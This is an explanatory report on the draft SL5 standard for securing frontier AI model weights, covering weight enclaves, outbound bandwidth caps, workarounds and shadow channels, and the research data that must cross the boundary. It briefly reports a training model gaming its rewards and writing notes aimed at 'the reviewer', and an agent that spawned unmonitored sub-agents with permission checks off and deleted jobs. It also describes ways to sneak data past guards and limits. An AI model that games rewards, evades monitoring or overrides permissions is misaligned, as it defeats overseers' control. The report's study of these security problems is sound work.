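# Will AI researchers work around strict rules on moving model weights?

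## What a weight enclave is and what its rules forbid

A weight enclave is an isolated part of an AI developer's computer network that holds the company's most capable models and lets very little data out. Its designers want to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing those models, and borrow heavily from how armed forces separate classified networks from ordinary ones. No frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) has publicly said it runs a complete enclave. So far there is a draft standard from March 2026, and the labs have some partial measures in place.

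### Weights, checkpoints and theft

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and software combines them with a user's input to produce an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines if they have enough computing power.

Labs save many copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during and after training, often with the extra data needed to resume training from each point. In February 2026 engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and lost three days of training, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Engineers use checkpoints to recover when something goes wrong, but a late one may be worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished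 model.

In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, said that a lab whose weights are stolen loses expensive intellectual property. She emphasized the loss of control more, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training and use the model for anything. Some safeguards are not in the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 ships with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, so a thief could take the weights without them.

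Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, while a typical written answer from it takes a few kilobytes. A lab can therefore cap the rate at which data leaves its secure network, so that answers get through but copying the weights would be too slow to be practical. But Thiergart pointed out that the algorithmic secrets behind a model can amount to a couple of lines of code, which any cap that permits useful work would let through.

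### Security levels and cross-domain solutions

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, set out the scale usually used to measure this kind of protection. Its five levels are defined by the attackers a lab could probably stop. Security Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals who attack opportunistically, and level 3 covers organized cybercriminals and many insiders. Level 4 is meant to hold against the routine operations of the most capable states, and Security Level 5 (SL5) against most of their top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force describes a top-priority operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

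Armed forces move data in and out of isolated networks using cross-domain solutions, which are devices or services that control what passes between networks of different security levels. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has built them for more than 30 years. According to AFRL's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, an access solution lets someone work on several networks from one machine while the networks stay separate, and a transfer solution moves the data itself. A transfer solution may be a diode, which passes data in one direction only, or a guard, which works in both directions and uses filters to check each item against release policy and look for hidden attacks. New types of data may need new filters, and AFRL advises customers to modify an existing product only when nothing available meets their needs. That policy is reasonable for an air force with settled message formats, but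 it would suit a research group that keeps inventing file formats less well.

A guard has to be able to interpret the data it inspects, so someone may get stolen weights past it by encrypting them or hiding them inside innocent-looking files. An outbound limit restricts the number of bits that leave, whatever they contain, which is why the designers of weight enclaves rely on it so heavily.

### The draft standard

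The fullest public version of the rules is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is at version 0.1, as is the SL5 Task Force's web copy (2026), which was updated on June 4, 2026. The task force is a non-profit project, and its standard is not binding. The acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that a listing does not imply endorsement. The standard is meant to let labs switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029, so this first version concentrates on things that take years to prepare. It covers buildings and chips in much more detail than researchers' daily work.

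The strictest rules apply to "covered models", the ones that a lab itself designates as capable enough to need SL5 protection.

**The air gap.** Thiergart and colleagues put model development, training and internal use on a network they call the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Each link between sites needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic. The rooms follow US government construction standards for handling intelligence material. Staff enter through interlocking double doors and may not bring in wireless devices or hold video calls. Outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for material designed to corrupt or manipulate a model.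 People review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

An air gap also prevents customers from using a covered model over the internet, unless the lab keeps another copy somewhere less secure, which would defeat the purpose. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was still an open question whether inference (running a trained model) could continue at SL5 at all. The draft allows inference for internal use. It is written for a lab close to automating AI research, on the expectation that a model there would earn more by doing research in-house than by serving the public.

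Weight enclaves are separate subnetworks inside the SL5 Network. Any system that needs direct access to a covered model's weights belongs in one, including systems for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs). Approved code can enter an enclave, and people or programs elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send requests to the model and receive answers. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much physical separation an enclave needs; it could be a rack, a room or a whole building.

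**The outbound limit** is a hardware cap at the enclave's boundary on how much data can leave in a given time. Because the cap is physical, it should hold even if an intruder has taken over the software inside undetected. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure and list the thresholds among their open questions. Each lab would work out its own limit from the size of its models and how long it wants theft to remain infeasible. They write that the mechanism depends on covered models being substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that a lab needs other controls where this is not the case.

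They suggest several ways to stay under the cap. A lab can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or process results there and send out only the aggregate. It can remove the "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Or the covered model can write a high-level plan for an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out. These would all save bandwidth, but most would do so by withholding detail that a researcher might have wanted. The reasoning text, for instance, is among the first things people read when trying to find out why a model misbehaved.

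**An enclave runs only code that has been tested and then cryptographically signed.** Ordinary computers run any program that hasn't been blocked. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the code, and the AI chips check signatures before they run anything, down to the small routines that perform individual mathematical operations.

Even that may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines individually authorized operations into a sequence that leaks data. One possible defense is a chip that accepts only approved sequences. Another is to fuse several operations into a larger routine and verify it as a unit. The draft leaves open whether either approach can handle the normal range of AI work, which is understandable because trying new sequences of operations is a large part of machine learning research. The hardware is not ready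 either, since some of the relevant protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor, which Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker may control.

Thiergart and colleagues prohibit **interactive coding** inside weight enclaves, which means working in a notebook or command line where someone types a few lines, looks at the result and decides what to type next. The rule takes up a single clause in the draft, but it may be the one researchers would notice soonest. To look at something odd in a covered model's internals, a researcher would have to write the complete program elsewhere, get it tested and signed, run it, and then study whatever output fits through the boundary. If the result raised another question, they would have to repeat the whole cycle.

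Sensitive operations need approval from two authorized people, and for operations on weights at least one of them must hold the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances. A lab can enforce this cryptographically by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. Two authorized people must also be present in the enclave's rooms at all times, and anyone without the top clearance, including visiting repair staff, needs a continuous escort. The draft's reason for these rules is that private companies cannot vet employees as thoroughly as governments can. Each lab decides which commands require the second approval, though the draft emphasizes those involving covered models and the keys that protect them, so the rule would burden a lab with a short list of commands much less than a lab with a long one.

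**Each enclave occupies a single physical facility.** A company may have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media with "appropriate physical safeguards", which the draft does not specify. This would hurt labs that spread one training run over several data centers, because the machines in such a run constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues accept that distributed training might prove infeasible. They speculate about a version in which couriers would carry the updates between sites once a day. They have also asked for evidence on whether any long-distance link can be secured against a capable state, since the answer could change the rule.

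The standard allows people to carry data on a drive, which bypasses the hardware cap. Unlike the cap, which works however people behave, a drive is only as safe as its encryption and the people who handle it.

### What stays possible outside the enclave

The wider SL5 Network has considerably looser rules. Thiergart and colleagues want it to support rapid prototyping, and they allow code there that has not been through full human review. Their main example is automated research, in which a covered model running in its enclave writes an experiment that then runs outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges. The wider network can also hold lower-risk models, which researchers can presumably work on interactively.

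The draft's full restrictions apply only to work that directly involves the best models. A researcher testing an idea on a small model would mainly notice the missing internet connection, which is a significant inconvenience for someone used to downloading software and papers all day. But some findings about small models do not carry over to large ones, and people who study the behavior or internals of the most capable systems cannot always use a smaller model instead.

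### How far the labs are from this

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4 and some well behind. She said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Her estimate was informal, and she noted that the labs had not published this information, but she was in regular contact with them.

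That same month, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold weights and two-party authorization for access to the weights. Both were still among the ten weight controls named in the company's August 2026 risk report, according to the commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, along with a list of approved programs and the division of the network into segments. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how tight the bandwidth limit is or who can get around it. The protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods out of scope, and says no frontier developer can currently protect against them.

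A later Anthropic post, dated August 31, 2026, describes slightly stricter controls. The company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights. To make these changes, the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These are real steps toward an enclave, but someone with the right authority can still make an exception to the default. That is harder to do when hardware limits how many bits can pass per second.

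An incident in the August risk report illustrates the remaining gap between current practice and the SL5 draft. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused it to launch more agents with permission checks switched off. These agents were not monitored, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented this. The SL5 draft would let agents run unreviewed code only in confined environments outside the enclave.

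The newest outside assessment rates the companies' security slightly lower than the companies do themselves. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staffer who has studied security at both labs, told the paper that they were "not even fully" there. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks better protection would mean isolating systems and restricting employees' access, which could slow model development. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without seeing its internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report. The dispute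 matters less because Anthropic itself says it cannot stop the kinds of attackers that levels 4 and 5 cover.

From January 1, 2027, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect weights against theft (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

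NIST, the US standards agency, published its own draft on AI data centers in July 2026 and took comments until late September. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is more modest than the SL5 draft. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, looks for security gaps and offers basic recommendations, but leaves buildings, supply chains and personnel to other work. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The storage systems it describes often acquire data from external sources and may share AI models with external parties. This is a fair picture of how AI data centers operate now, but a lab that adopted the SL5 draft for its covered models would have to give up most of this outside contact.

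## Exceptions, workarounds and shadow channels

Rules on transferring model weights can gradually lose their effect, a process called erosion, even if no one steals a model. Researchers ask permission to skip a step, skip it without asking, or persuade the company to drop it, and after a while the written rules no longer match what happens on the network.

An exception is a departure from a rule, approved by someone with authority over that rule. A workaround avoids a rule without such approval in order to get legitimate work done. A shadow channel is a workaround that has become a regular, shared way to move data outside approved routes.

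Suppose a researcher wants to take a file of readings from a covered model's internals out of the enclave, but the file exceeds the outbound limit. The head of security could grant an exception by letting the researcher carry it out on an encrypted drive. Cutting the file into small pieces and sending them out over a weekend labeled as ordinary model answers would be a workaround. The workaround becomes a shadow channel once colleagues start using it and someone writes a script for it.

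The same file could also leave through theft, if the researcher means to sell it, or by accident, if a badly configured backup system copies it. The lab might also formally relax the rule by raising the limit for everyone. Transfers within the new limit would no longer be violations, so the number of violations would fall even as more data left.

These terms describe purpose and permission, but they indicate little about danger. An intruder on the network can use the team's script as easily as the team can.

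Most research on workarounds comes from hospitals, where the definitions differ slightly. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a Dutch study, defines them as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". The word "temporary" would exclude shadow channels, the workarounds a lab should worry about most. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, found that some behavior was hard to classify without knowing its cause. A nurse who skips checking a patient's wristband because the check takes too long has worked around the rule, while one who forgets has made a mistake. Data transfers can be hard to classify for the same reason, since network logs show that data left but seldom why.

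### Hard cases

**A standing exception that nobody reviews** is still an exception, because someone with authority approved it, but the approval covered only particular people, data and circumstances. If a security chief once let a team export files from a mid-sized model, and the team now relies on that approval to export files from the lab's best model, the new exports are workarounds. An auditor can tell approved exports from workarounds only if the original approval stated its limits.

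An exception requires a decision that someone could later point to, made by a person with authority over the rule. A manager who tacitly approves a workaround has not granted one. Under the SL5 draft, even a research manager's explicit approval would often not be enough, because sensitive operations need two authorized people. The team will probably take the manager's silence as permission anyway, so one person's workaround can easily spread to the rest of the team.

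Whether a researcher breaks a rule by retyping a result from a screen depends on how the lab wrote the rule. If the rules cover only electronic transfers, retyping complies. If results may leave only through the checked boundary, retyping is a workaround, though one that is harmless to the weights. Someone typing 40 words a minute, or about 200 characters, would need roughly 19,000 years to type out a two-terabyte model, but less than five minutes to type out an algorithmic secret a few lines long.

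**A tool that caches data outside the enclave by default** causes an accident the first time, because nobody chose to move the data. Approval of the tool doesn't cover the cache if the approver didn't know about it. The caching becomes a workaround when someone notices it and keeps using the tool because the copies are handy, and a shadow channel when the team starts to rely on them. The software behaves the same way in all three cases, so the lab would have to find out who knew about the cache to tell which one it is dealing with.

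### Practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, attributed the accident to practical drift, which he described as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adjusts the rules to suit its daily work, in ways that seem sensible locally. These adjustments cause trouble when one unit depends on another to follow the original rule.

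The fighters were supposed to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they flew to the town of Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for the journey in, instead of switching to the one for the zone. The operation's commander testified that he had been told this was a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. But the order listing which aircraft fighter pilots should call in ordinary radio mode omitted the Black Hawks.

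The fighter pilots departed from their orders too, by not reporting the unidentified aircraft to the command team on a nearby radar plane, who had the authority to stop the pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, quotes a representative of the accident board as saying that making such a report "may not have been common practice". Officials from the operation told GAO that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem at the time. Snook is more forgiving and concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict.

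That disagreement does not affect the exception to the sweep, which is the part of the story most relevant to a weight enclave. Someone had approved the exception for a good reason, but it was dangerous because the people relying on the rule did not know about it. A lab would have a similar problem if its monitoring staff assumed that no drives left the enclave while another office signed them out every week.

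### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined this phrase in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. People often use the phrase to mean that staff get used to breaking rules. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that Vaughan began her study expecting to find this, but found something different in the records.

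*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) describes how engineers and managers responded to years of hot gas damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They had expected no damage. When they found some, they analyzed it and judged it acceptable because a second ring would hold if the first failed. They then used that decision as a basis for assessing later flights, and accepted more damage over time. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, which the engineers took as a sign that they understood the problem.

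They did all of this in formal reviews. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every launch decision rule, and she calls what happened conformity rather than deviance. This kind of erosion comes from exceptions, and it can happen even when all the paperwork is completed and signed.

A lab would get even less warning than NASA did. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings when the boosters came back, but copying a model leaves the original where it was. If a lab grants an exception and sees nothing go wrong, it cannot easily tell whether the exception was safe or a thief used it unnoticed. Twenty exceptions with no visible problem may make the next one easier to approve, even though they provide very little evidence about the risk.

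Stricter rules did not solve NASA's problems. After *Challenger*, the official response was to fix the joint, replace the managers held responsible and tighten the decision rules. The shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, and Hond writes that the investigation, whose board included Vaughan, reached findings similar to the earlier ones.

Snook and Vaughan each started from a disaster and worked backward. Their accounts are good evidence of how a rule can lose its effect, but they cannot show how common this is in organizations that have not had a disaster.

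### Shadow security

Interviews at an ordinary company give a better idea of everyday behavior. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analyzed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of a large multinational. They worked in the United States or Britain, in jobs ranging from network maintenance to finance. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies and did not press people to admit breaking them.

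The employees cared about security. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway:

- 47 described situations in which following the rules slowed down their main work.
- 53 said security measures had blocked a task, and 43 reported resorting to unapproved methods in response.
- 38 said that slow IT support and slow access procedures sometimes forced them to find their own solutions.
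- 13 described people using colleagues' accounts because getting their own took too long. One new team member reportedly waited about four months for access and got it shortly before leaving.

Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for practices that security-conscious employees invent when they think they cannot follow the official policy. The term is broader than "shadow channel" because it includes precautions people take on their own. One employee copied files using an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it, apparently believing that this made the method reasonably safe, although deleted files can often be recovered.

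Another employee, who had trouble receiving documents through the company's filters, said "the first trick that was taught to me" was to ask senders to change the file extension. A filter at the boundary of a weight enclave would be harder to bypass, but the example shows that employees can learn workarounds from colleagues.

Managers often helped employees with shadow security. Twenty-nine employees said their managers controlled access to data, yet the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that the organization permitted shadow security implicitly and team managers permitted it explicitly. By the definitions above, some of those arrangements were exceptions, because the managers had authority over access, while others were workarounds that managers approved without the authority to do so.

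The numbers count what volunteers at one company chose to mention in an interview, not how often anyone broke a rule. The company also had nothing like the vetting or physical controls of an SL5 facility. Still, employees who volunteer for a study that their chief information security officer promoted are unlikely to be the most careless.

### Workarounds in hospitals

Hospitals offer more direct measurements. Many use bar codes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they do not match. The nurse can override the system but has to give a reason.

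*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital map out the ways its process could fail, and analyzed override logs. They identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, they did steps in the wrong order, typically recording that a patient had taken a medicine before it happened. In the other seven, they added unauthorized steps. For example, nurses stuck copies of patients' bar codes on doorjambs, carts and clipboards, or wore several on their sleeves, so that they could scan them without going to the bedside.

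None of the workarounds was malicious. The researchers listed 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands, and carts too big to fit into patients' rooms. Sometimes the bar code was unreadable because someone had covered it with a label reminding staff to scan it.

The logs came from four of the hospitals and covered December 2005. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of recorded medications (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2% of patient identifications (6,035 of 142,203). Koppel and colleagues say that these figures are not rates of workarounds. In this report's terms, many overrides are closer to exceptions that nurses grant themselves, since the system allows them and keeps a record.

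A nurse who scans a copied bar code on a doorjamb produces a scan that looks normal. Koppel and colleagues learned of this practice from observation, interviews and meetings, and do not list the logs among their sources for it. A lab that counted only the exceptions in its records could miss its shadow channels in the same way.

The reasons in the logs were not very informative either. For roughly three quarters of the medication overrides, the nurse reported that the code would not scan, without saying why. Nurses attributed only 35 overrides to scanning being slower or harder than another method. Yet when Koppel and colleagues combined all their evidence, they linked that cause to 14 of the 15 types of workaround. People may be reluctant to write in an official record that they skipped a step because it took too long.

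The nurses knew that researchers were watching them, which probably made them more careful. The Dutch researchers later avoided this problem by using disguised observation. Koppel and colleagues also warn that they may have left out some workarounds that had already become accepted "best practices".

The system was still useful. Over a later 12-month period, nurses at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 alerts, for instance by switching to the right medicine. A rule that people sometimes work around can still prevent many honest mistakes, but it does less against a spy, who needs only one workaround and will look for it.

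Bar-code workarounds were still a concern 16 years after Koppel and colleagues published their findings. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that the patient safety group ECRI included them in its top ten concerns for 2024.

### A simple model of pressure

These cases suggest a rough way to predict which transfer rules will cause trouble. The pressure on a rule depends on how often a task has to cross the boundary (*n* times a week), how long each crossing delays the work (*d* hours) and what an hour of delay costs (*c*):

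pressure = *n* × *d* × *c*

Security procedures may leave computers idle and cause missed deadlines, as well as use up paid staff time. How often a procedure comes up matters more than people tend to expect. In an invented example, an approval that takes two working days and comes up twice a year uses 32 working hours a year. A 20-minute check that comes up 15 times a day uses five hours a day, and passes that total on the seventh working day. A lab that reviewed only its slowest procedures would overlook the check, which is the more serious problem.

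Pressure does not have to end in a workaround. Researchers can put up with the delay, drop the task, ask for an exception or lobby to change the rule. A workaround becomes attractive when an easier route exists and the expected penalty is small. If the easier route takes *e* hours, and a person who uses it has a probability *p* of suffering a penalty *F*, then using it once pays when

*c* × (*d* − *e*) > *p* × *F*

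This second formula leaves out frequency because it covers a single crossing. Frequency matters again when the easier route takes effort to build, which is how the model explains shadow channels. A researcher is unlikely to write a script to avoid one 20-minute wait, but a script that avoids 15 waits a day would soon save more time than it took to write, and colleagues could then use it without writing their own.

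The risk of being punished for using a shadow channel may also fall as more people use it. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that when rule-breaking is widespread, a company would have to discipline an unmanageable number of employees, and that sanctions do not deter people if nobody enforces them.

Hardware controls remove the easier route for moving weights, but researchers are still under pressure to move them. They may turn to an encrypted drive or ask for a higher outbound limit.

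The model fits much of the evidence. Koppel and colleagues recommend that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it", which means making *d* smaller than *e*. Nineteen of the employees in Kirlappos and colleagues' study said they behaved securely because it took little effort or was a by-product of something they were doing anyway. But neither study tested the formulas, and nobody has measured these quantities inside a weight enclave. The model can help rank tasks by how much trouble they are likely to cause, but it cannot predict how many workarounds a lab will have.

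It also leaves out people's beliefs and conscience. Some people follow a burdensome rule because they believe in its purpose, and AI researchers who fear what a stolen model could do may be among them. Conscience can also lead people to work around a rule. Some nurses muted alarms to avoid disturbing patients, and *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the tension in using workarounds to be a "good nurse". A safety researcher who needs data to investigate a dangerous model might feel a similar tension.

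Colleagues' example can also make people more or less careful. The employee who changed file extensions learned to do so at work, but 20 participants in the same study said colleagues had encouraged them to be more careful. One had a teammate who would turn the display upside down on any computer left unlocked.

The model also leaves out the effect of past decisions and ignorance of the rules. Earlier decisions had changed what NASA's engineers thought was normal, so they did not weigh each launch afresh. People who have never heard of a rule aren't weighing whether to follow it, and several of the 31 causes in the hospital study involved poor training or staff who did not know the policy.

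Finally, the formulas treat each rule separately, while people experience all of them together. Kirlappos and colleagues use the idea of a "compliance budget", the limited effort employees will put into security before they start cutting corners. One man in their study carried two laptops because neither let him do his whole job. He was still following the rules, but Kirlappos and colleagues warn that someone in his position may end up taking only the laptop with wider access and doing everything on it.

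## Research that needs more data out than the limit allows

An outbound limit works only if weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Ryan Greenblatt favored such a limit before the SL5 draft, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), partly because counting the bits that leave a building is much simpler than securing every computer inside it. But the assumption that weights are much larger than outputs is safer for some research tasks than for others.

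Suppose a lab wants copying a model to take at least a time *T*. If the weights fill *W* bytes, then

limit = *W* / *T*

and a legitimate file of *s* bytes needs

time to leave = *s* / limit = *T* × (*s* / *W*)

Once a lab has chosen how long the weights should take to send out, the time any other file takes depends only on its size relative to the weights. If the lab chooses a year, a file 1% as large as the weights takes about 3.7 days.

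### A worked example

A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB. For theft to take a year, a lab would have to limit outgoing data to about 32 kB per second, or 2.7 GB a day. These inputs are illustrative, and no lab has published its limit.

The table also gives results for a 30-day period and for a model ten times larger. The evaluation transcripts are full records of 10,000 test runs, each 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, at four bytes per token. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The activations file covers one million tokens at a single layer, with 16,384 values per token and two bytes per value. The times in the table assume that nothing else is leaving the enclave.

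| | 1 TB model, one year | 1 TB model, 30 days | 10 TB model, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per second | 32 kB | 386 kB | 317 kB |
| Limit per day | 2.7 GB | 33 GB | 27 GB |
| Daily share for each of 500 researchers | 5.5 MB | 67 MB | 55 MB |
| Uncompressed text, tokens per second | 7,900 | 96,000 | 79,000 |
| Error log (1 MB) | 32 seconds | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 evaluation transcripts (2 GB) | 18 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
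| Activations (33 GB) | 12 days | 24 hours | 29 hours |
| The weights | 1 year | 30 days | 1 year |

Current models probably fall between the first column and the last. Roy Rinberg's post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) assumes that a frontier model's weights take up 1 TB. A commenter replied that Elon Musk had said Grok 3 and Grok 4 have three trillion parameters, and that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report mentioned "multi-terabyte model weights". The commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

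A lab with a 10 TB model may not benefit from the last column. If the same enclave also holds a 1 TB model that needs a year's protection, the limit has to be low enough to protect the smaller model. Larger models also tend to have wider layers, which make their activation files larger.

Some valuable things are too small for the limit to protect. Labs can specialize a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose. According to Rinberg's post, a typical adapter is 10 to 200 MB. At 32 kB per second, sending out 100 MB takes less than an hour. An adapter is not much use without the model it modifies, but if that model is public, anyone who steals the adapter can use it.

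The length of the protected period depends on how fast the lab thinks it would notice a theft. Rinberg treats the limit as a way to slow a theft that might otherwise finish before anyone could react, giving monitoring staff days or weeks to stop it. A lab that trusts its monitoring could choose 30 days instead of a year, and its researchers could then get 12 times as much data out.

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that introducing its outbound controls had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It called the controls "preliminary" and said it expected to reach limits low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult. If the company tightens the limits, research that fits under them now may no longer fit.

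### Sharing the allowance

In the first column, each of 500 researchers gets 5.5 MB a day, enough for 27 of the evaluation transcripts. Researchers who run programs that query the model all day would notice this limit, but those who ask it questions and read the answers themselves never would.

Rinberg estimated that about 20 colleagues in AI safety together receive 5 GB of data a week from AI models, including through coding agents. That is about 36 MB per person per day, more than six times the share in the first column but well within the shares in the other two. This rough estimate covers people using commercial models from outside a lab. Staff who build and test the models could easily use more.

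The limit also caps the model's total output to everyone outside the enclave at roughly 8,000 uncompressed tokens per second. If each agent writes, say, 50 tokens per second, that is enough for 160 agents running continuously, or about one for every three researchers, which is very few for a lab that relies on agents for much of its research. When Anthropic explained its security overhaul in August 2026, it said that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional approaches to access and monitoring.

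The limit applies only to data going out, which helps a little because agents typically read far more than they write. Rinberg's colleagues sent about 20 times as much data to the models as they got back. An agent in the enclave could therefore read long documents and experimental results without using any of the allowance, and only its commands, code and reports would count against it.

All of this assumes that the model produces text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured traffic on a small cluster while it ran several kinds of model. An image generator handling one request every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kB per second, 22 times the limit in the first column. A covered model that produced images for outside use would need a much looser limit or another form of protection.

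Demand also comes in bursts. If everyone starts an evaluation on Monday morning, a fixed rate creates a queue, while the unused allowance from Sunday night is lost. In the comments on his post, Rinberg suggests token bucket rate limiting (these tokens are units of permission, not pieces of text). Allowance builds up at a steady rate to a fixed maximum, and users can use it as fast as they like until it runs out. With a bucket that holds one day's allowance, the 2 GB of transcripts could leave almost at once, but other people would then have to wait for the bucket to refill.

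### Evaluation transcripts

The 10,000 transcripts are within the limit, but they would use about three quarters of the lab's daily allowance. A lab that exported a set like this for each new checkpoint would soon have no allowance left for other work.

Recording a pass or fail for every run in the same evaluation takes only 10,000 bits in total, or 1,250 bytes. But a score does not show how the model got it. The model that Anthropic rolled back in February 2026 had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. People find behavior like this by reading what the model wrote.

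Nobody will read all 500 million tokens, though. A random 1% of the transcripts should be enough for people to read, and at 20 MB it would leave in under 11 minutes. The reason to export the whole set is to search and analyze it with software outside the enclave, but the lab could run at least some of that software inside.

In the comments on Greenblatt's post, a former defense contractor employee described a researcher who runs automated tests involving many model queries and wants to analyze all the output in a notebook, or who wants to download the server logs. Greenblatt agreed that employees could account for a high fraction of all output, but thought the total would probably still be comparable to or smaller than the size of the weights. If it were larger, a lab could put the employees' computers in a data center next door, with its own limit on what leaves.

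Under that proposal, researchers could get a looser limit between the model and the building next door, while the strict limit would apply between that building and the rest of the world. The lab would accept a greater risk that weights reach the building next door. Greenblatt thought this might be better than weights ending up somewhere arbitrary, since the lab would control the computing hardware in that building.

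### Interpretability data

Activations are a more serious problem because they are much larger than the text that produces them. In the example, a token that takes up four bytes as text produces 32,768 bytes of activations at one layer, about 8,000 times as much. One million tokens is only the length of 20 evaluation transcripts. Exporting their activations from 100 layers instead of one would take more than three years, and by then the lab would have little reason to protect the model.

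If interpretability systems run inside the enclave, as the SL5 draft requires, researchers never need to move the raw activations out, and the results can be very small. For example, the average activation at that layer over all million tokens is a list of 16,384 numbers, which takes up 33 kB and can be sent out in about a second.

However, a researcher can only ask for an average if they already know they need one. Much interpretability work starts with someone noticing a strange pattern and plotting the data in several ways to see what it is. The ban on interactive coding inside the enclave would make this much slower. The limit would probably change how people work on this task more than on any other in the table, because the data is too big to take out and exploring it inside the enclave is slow.

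### Checkpoints and training across sites

The lab sets the limit low enough that sending a checkpoint out over the network would take too long to be useful. A checkpoint that includes the extra data needed to resume training is larger than the weights alone and would take even longer.

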